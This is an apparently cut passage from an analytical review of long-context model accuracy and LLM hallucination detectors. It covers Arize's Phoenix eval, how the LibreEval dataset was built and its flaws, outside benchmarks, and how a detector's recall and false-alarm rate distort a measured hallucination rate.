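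Researchers disagree about whether long contexts hurt performance because of their length or their content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In one experiment, the researchers hid the extra tokens from the model but left the gap where they had been, and accuracy still dropped.

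Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that last experiment. Liu gave small open models a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. On one model, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The gap left by hiding text may therefore have caused the drop in accuracy.

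Liu's alternative explanation depends on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of the context influences the next word. If the evidence has an attention score of *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the evidence scores 10 and each of 1,000 filler tokens scores 0. Softmax exponentiates these scores, so the evidence gets about 22,026 out of 23,026, or 96% of the weight. Adding another token that also scores 10 cuts the evidence's share to 49%, a much larger loss than the 4% taken by all the filler.

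In Liu's shorter tests, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Nothing in the text marked which code was right, so even a careful person would have had to guess. Chroma's distractors are a fairer test of reading, because a careful reader could rule them out. Liu's result is still useful to a shop that has an out-of-date returns page up beside the current one. The shop should remove the old page, since even a better model cannot reliably choose between two undated policies.

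Input length can still matter when a model has to reason. Liu found that padding exam questions with blank space to 4,096 tokens reduced one model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. Liu's models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters in the code-finding tests, so the largest current models may respond differently.

### What current models can do

The 2024 results on finding text are obsolete. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the model's scores on MRCR, a test that asks a model to pick out one particular item from a long conversation containing several similar ones. With eight similar items, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% at the same lengths. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, thought OpenAI might have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts.

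MRCR, unlike Kamradt's test, includes competing text, but the model still only has to find an item. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues asked somewhat older models to combine facts and cite the lines supporting their answers in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026). One test used 50 questions about news stories, each needing two to four facts. Given every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. When the models instead received ten chunks from a search of all 609 articles, the figures fell to 60%, 48% and 44%. The search had found every needed fact for only 19% of the questions.

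Most of the errors in the second condition therefore probably began with the search, which supports the emphasis on retrieval in Arize's tutorial. The size of the gap is less certain, because the search had to cover many more articles and the sample was small. Even when given the right articles, GPT-5 got about one question in seven wrong.

Larger collections make the whole task harder. In *CorporateBench*, Labutov (2026) simulated the documents of firms with up to 10,000 employees. Five models did steadily worse as the collections approached a realistic size of more than 230,000 documents.

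Banerjee and colleagues also found that models can answer correctly while using the text poorly. In another test, the context included one sentence about a character, such as that he is vegan, and a second stating a fact relevant to the question. GPT-5 cited each sentence at least 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 65% of the time and the second 21%. A model may skip the second sentence because it learned the fact in training. This does no harm unless the supplied text differs from what the model learned, as a shop's own policy easily might. When the second sentence contradicted common knowledge, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2, both open models.

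Prompts also affect accuracy. On the harder needle questions, asking for citations raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points in contexts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but it did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

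## How accurate are the hallucination detectors?

Arize's most detailed accuracy figures for Phoenix's hallucination eval are also its oldest. Arize AI tested seven judge models, all now obsolete. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72, so nearly all its flags were right but it missed more than a quarter of the hallucinations. Claude 2 erred the other way, with few misses but more false alarms. Arize also gave each model an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

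$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only when both are high. Claude 2 came first at 0.87, and GPT-4 came third at 0.82.

The test data were almost certainly HaluEval, a public benchmark from 2023. LastMile AI, another vendor, names HaluEval as the benchmark Arize cited for Phoenix, and Arize's *Benchmarking Hallucination Evals*, a notebook of test code, downloads HaluEval's question-answering section. The wrong answers in HaluEval come from a language model that was prompted to write them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question-answering section has 20,000 examples, half of them hallucinated, and that its typical reference text is only about 320 characters long. A shop's returns page is longer, and the shop's AI assistant presumably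 gets far fewer than half its answers wrong.

Newer figures from Arize are much less specific. Arize's older guide, *Use Phoenix Evaluators*, set a target of 70% to 85% for F1. Arize now states that all its ready-made judge prompts reach at least 85% on benchmarks, but it doesn't give precision or recall, or name the judge or the data. Claude 2's old result would meet that standard even with its wrong flags. The notebook lists later judges, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, without any results. Arize also urges teams to adapt the faithfulness prompt to their own use, and once they do, a benchmark of the original prompt no longer measures their detector's accuracy.

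### How Arize built LibreEval

In April 2025, Arize released its own dataset and toolkit, which it presented in Deep Papers' *LibreEval* (2025), an episode of its podcast. John Gilhuly, who ran developer relations at Arize, said in the episode that large models had probably trained on HaluEval by then and might do well on it for that reason. Customers had also complained about the cost of using large models as judges. Gilhuly described the work as a team effort from several parts of the company. The written report, Arize's *LibreEval*, lists no authors, so it should not count as Dhinakaran's own research.

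The team first scraped public websites, including Investopedia, MedlinePlus and MongoDB's documentation. A language model picked the most interesting passage from each page. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model then wrote questions about the passages. Just over half were ordinary, and the team designed the rest to be tricky, for instance by including a contradiction or asking about the future.

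The same three models wrote the answers. Some prompts asked for a sincere answer based on the passage. Others asked for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong date, a subtle exaggeration or a missing detail. Finally, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 7B each labelled every answer with Phoenix's older hallucination prompt, and the majority decided. (A recap by Arize AI gives Llama 3.2 as the third judge, but the full report names Qwen throughout.)

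The resulting dataset has 74,917 labelled examples in seven languages, about 70% of them in English. The judges labelled 1,984 of the 22,165 sincere English answers as hallucinated, or 9%. When the prompt asked for an error, the judges found one only 51% of the time.

Omissions account for part of that low figure. When the prompt told a model to leave out critical details, the judges labelled 91% of its answers factual. Arize suggests that models tend to write complete answers anyway. But leaving something out adds no unsupported information, so the judges may have had no reason to flag it. If the shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a laptop, but not that the box must be unopened, this eval would probably pass the answer.

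For a shop, the most important finding is that detectors do worse on natural hallucinations, which occur in sincere answers, than on deliberate ones. Untuned models had 22.2% lower recall on the natural ones. Arize does not specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion, and its summary page, *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, gives the drop as about 35%. Both figures would be right if average recall fell from 63% to 41%, a drop of 22 points or 35 percent, but this is only a guess. The same page lists as a key finding that deliberate hallucinations are harder to detect, which contradicts both figures.

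Some of the drop may come from bad labels. If the three judges wrongly flagged 3% of the sincere answers that were sound, about 600 of the 1,984 natural "hallucinations" would not be hallucinations. A detector that correctly passed those answers would still score lower on recall.

Arize used the English examples to train cheaper detectors, including one built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model small enough for a company to run itself. Gilhuly said tuning it cost about $30. Its F1 on HaluEval was 38% below GPT-4o-mini's before tuning and 7% below afterwards. But Arize reports that the small model's precision fell by 13% to 16%, so it raised more false alarms as it caught more hallucinations.

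Arize used HaluEval, the benchmark it had set out to replace, for that comparison because its own test set had a flaw. The team had removed only exact copies of whole examples, so the same question, or a reworded version of it, could appear in both the training and the test data. A tuned model could therefore score well partly because it had been trained on the same or similar questions.

LibreEval also favours two of the models it ranks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the untuned models, but they had helped write the questions and answers. They also cast two of the three votes on every label, so any label they agreed on was treated as correct. Arize acknowledges that writing the data may have helped them, but their control of the labels is the bigger problem.

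### Do model judges beat people?

Arize trusts the judges' labels because it compared them with labels from people it hired through a service called Labelbox. The people labelled 100 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the judges on 81. Arize's team then reviewed the answers and found the judges right on 92 and the people right on 85.

There were only two possible labels, so exactly one side was right in each of the 19 disagreements. The judges finished seven ahead, so they were right in 13 and the people in 6. If the two sides were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The result is consistent with the judges being more accurate, but 19 disagreements are too few to be sure.

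An earlier check of 100 answers is weaker still, because the labellers could see the judges' verdicts. The labellers agreed with 96 of the verdicts. Arize reports that the judges were right 94 times and the labellers 93, but if everyone labelled every answer, four disagreements could only produce a gap of zero, two or four between those scores.

The team that built the dataset decided which side was right, and Arize does not mention hiding from them which label came from which side. On the podcast, Gilhuly told listeners to take the result "with a grain of salt". Arize had little control over who the labellers were or how long they spent on each case, and Gilhuly thought the labellers could have done better in a more controlled test. In the written report, Arize is more confident and calls the judges "highly reliable". It uses the judges' majority verdict as the final label, even for the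 15,024 examples that people also labelled.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses a better procedure for this kind of dispute. When a model's verdict differs from a benchmark's label, people review the case again with both labels in view. They spend their time on the contested cases and can also find mistakes in the benchmark. For future work, Arize similarly proposes that people focus on answers on which the three judges disagree.

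### Tests from outside Arize

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, found a much larger difference in detector accuracy between deliberate and natural hallucinations than Arize did. A detector they trained on labelled examples had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on two sets of natural hallucinations. When they plotted the answers by their embeddings, HaluEval's deliberate errors were separate from the sound answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them. A detector can apparently learn to recognize the style of deliberate errors without learning to check an answer against its source.

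One of the two natural sets was TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' own dataset, which has 3,224 examples and reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and up to six people checked each example. To get enough hallucinations, the researchers chose questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the known correct one. The errors are therefore natural, but the 35% hallucination rate is not typical of ordinary use.

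A plain LLM judge did well compared with the trained detectors in their tests, which supports Dhinakaran's preference for judges. They also found that trained detectors perform worse when the errors in their training labels are systematic rather than random. Arize trained its small detectors on labels from three models, two of which had also written many of the answers, so those labels may contain systematic errors.

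Newer judges still make many errors on question answering. *SIRIN* (2026) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a set of natural hallucinations labeled by humans. On the question-answering part, GPT-5.4-mini scored an F1 of 60% without fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 44% before fine-tuning and 71% afterwards. Both GPT-5.4-mini and the tuned Qwen3-4B scored above 85% when checking text written from structured data, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of answer it checks. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

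Researchers often report a different measure, AUROC, which makes the same detectors look better. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC on those RAGTruth questions was 89%. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), the best of nine small judges scored 79% to 91% on three datasets. AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a shop cannot use it to predict how many of its flags will be right.

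Phoenix's eval did well in a small outside test in June 2026. Ermut, in *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, ran three vendors' detectors on 50 correct answers and 50 fabricated ones. Phoenix caught 42 of the 50 fabrications and raised 2 false alarms. A detector from Weights & Biases caught 43, also with 2 false alarms, and one from Comet caught only 22 but raised no false alarms. The cases were easy, though, and closer to those in HaluEval than to a real assistant's mistakes. In one, the source text said a hotel company's headquarters was in Delhi, and the fabricated answer said Mumbai.

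Cleanlab, which sells a competing detector, published a comparison that came out in favour of its own product. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana and Mueller (2025) tested that product on six datasets against an ordinary LLM judge and three models built for the task. They counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, which is broader than Arize's definition. More usefully, they found that the rankings changed a lot with the subject. Some of the specially trained models were good on medical questions but little better than chance on passages that required counting or arithmetic. No detector was very accurate on a set of simplified explanations.

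### From flags to a hallucination rate

Even a detector with known accuracy can give a misleading hallucination rate, because its precision depends on how common hallucinations are. GPT-4's old figures show that it caught 72 of every 100 hallucinated answers and that 93% of its flags were right. If Arize's test data had equal numbers of hallucinated and sound answers, GPT-4 raised about 77 flags for every 100 of each, and about 5.4 of those flags were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 5.4%.

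Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 90 contain a hallucination, matching the 9% rate among LibreEval's sincere answers. GPT-4 would catch about 65 of them, but it would also flag 5.4% of the 910 sound answers, or about 49. Only 57% of its 114 flags would be right, rather than 93%, and the shop would see a hallucination rate of 11.4%. The table shows the same calculation for other judges, using results from Arize and Ermut.

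| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 44% | 0% | 40 | 100% |
| Phoenix's eval, as Ermut tested it | 84% | 4% | 112 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 5.4% | 114 | 57% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 23.8% | 302 | 28% |

An assistant that hallucinates in 9% of its answers could thus appear to do so in 4% or in 30%, depending on the detector. Claude 2 had the best F1 in Arize's benchmark but would exaggerate the rate most, because a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable on balanced data inflates the estimate far more when ten in eleven answers are sound.

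A team that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the true share of hallucinated answers, the measured rate is

$$m = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = \frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

For GPT-4, this gives (0.114 − 0.054)/(0.72 − 0.054), which returns the true 9%.

Uncorrected rates also understate improvements. Suppose the shop fixes its search and the true rate falls by a third, from 9% to 6%. The rate GPT-4 measures would fall by less than a fifth, from 11.4% to 9.4%, because most of the false alarms remain.

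The correction only works if *r* and *f* describe the answers the shop is checking now. Suppose the true rate stays at 9%, but customers start asking more complicated questions and the false-alarm rate rises unnoticed from 5.4% to 8%. The old correction would then give 12.6%, and the shop might look for a fault in an assistant that had not changed. Overestimating recall makes the corrected rate too low. If recall is 72% on a benchmark of deliberate errors but 22 points lower on natural ones, the corrected rate comes out at 6% instead of 9%. A new judge model, a revised prompt or a different answer-writing model could also change *r* and *f*.

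To keep the estimates of the detector's recall and false-alarm rate current, someone has to label a random sample of the shop's own answers, including ones the detector passed. With 300 sound answers, sampling error in the false-alarm rate alone leaves the corrected hallucination rate uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a true 9% could come out anywhere from 5.5% to 12.5%. Estimating recall takes more labelling because it requires real hallucinations. If 9% of answers contain one, a team would have to label about 1,100 answers to find 100.
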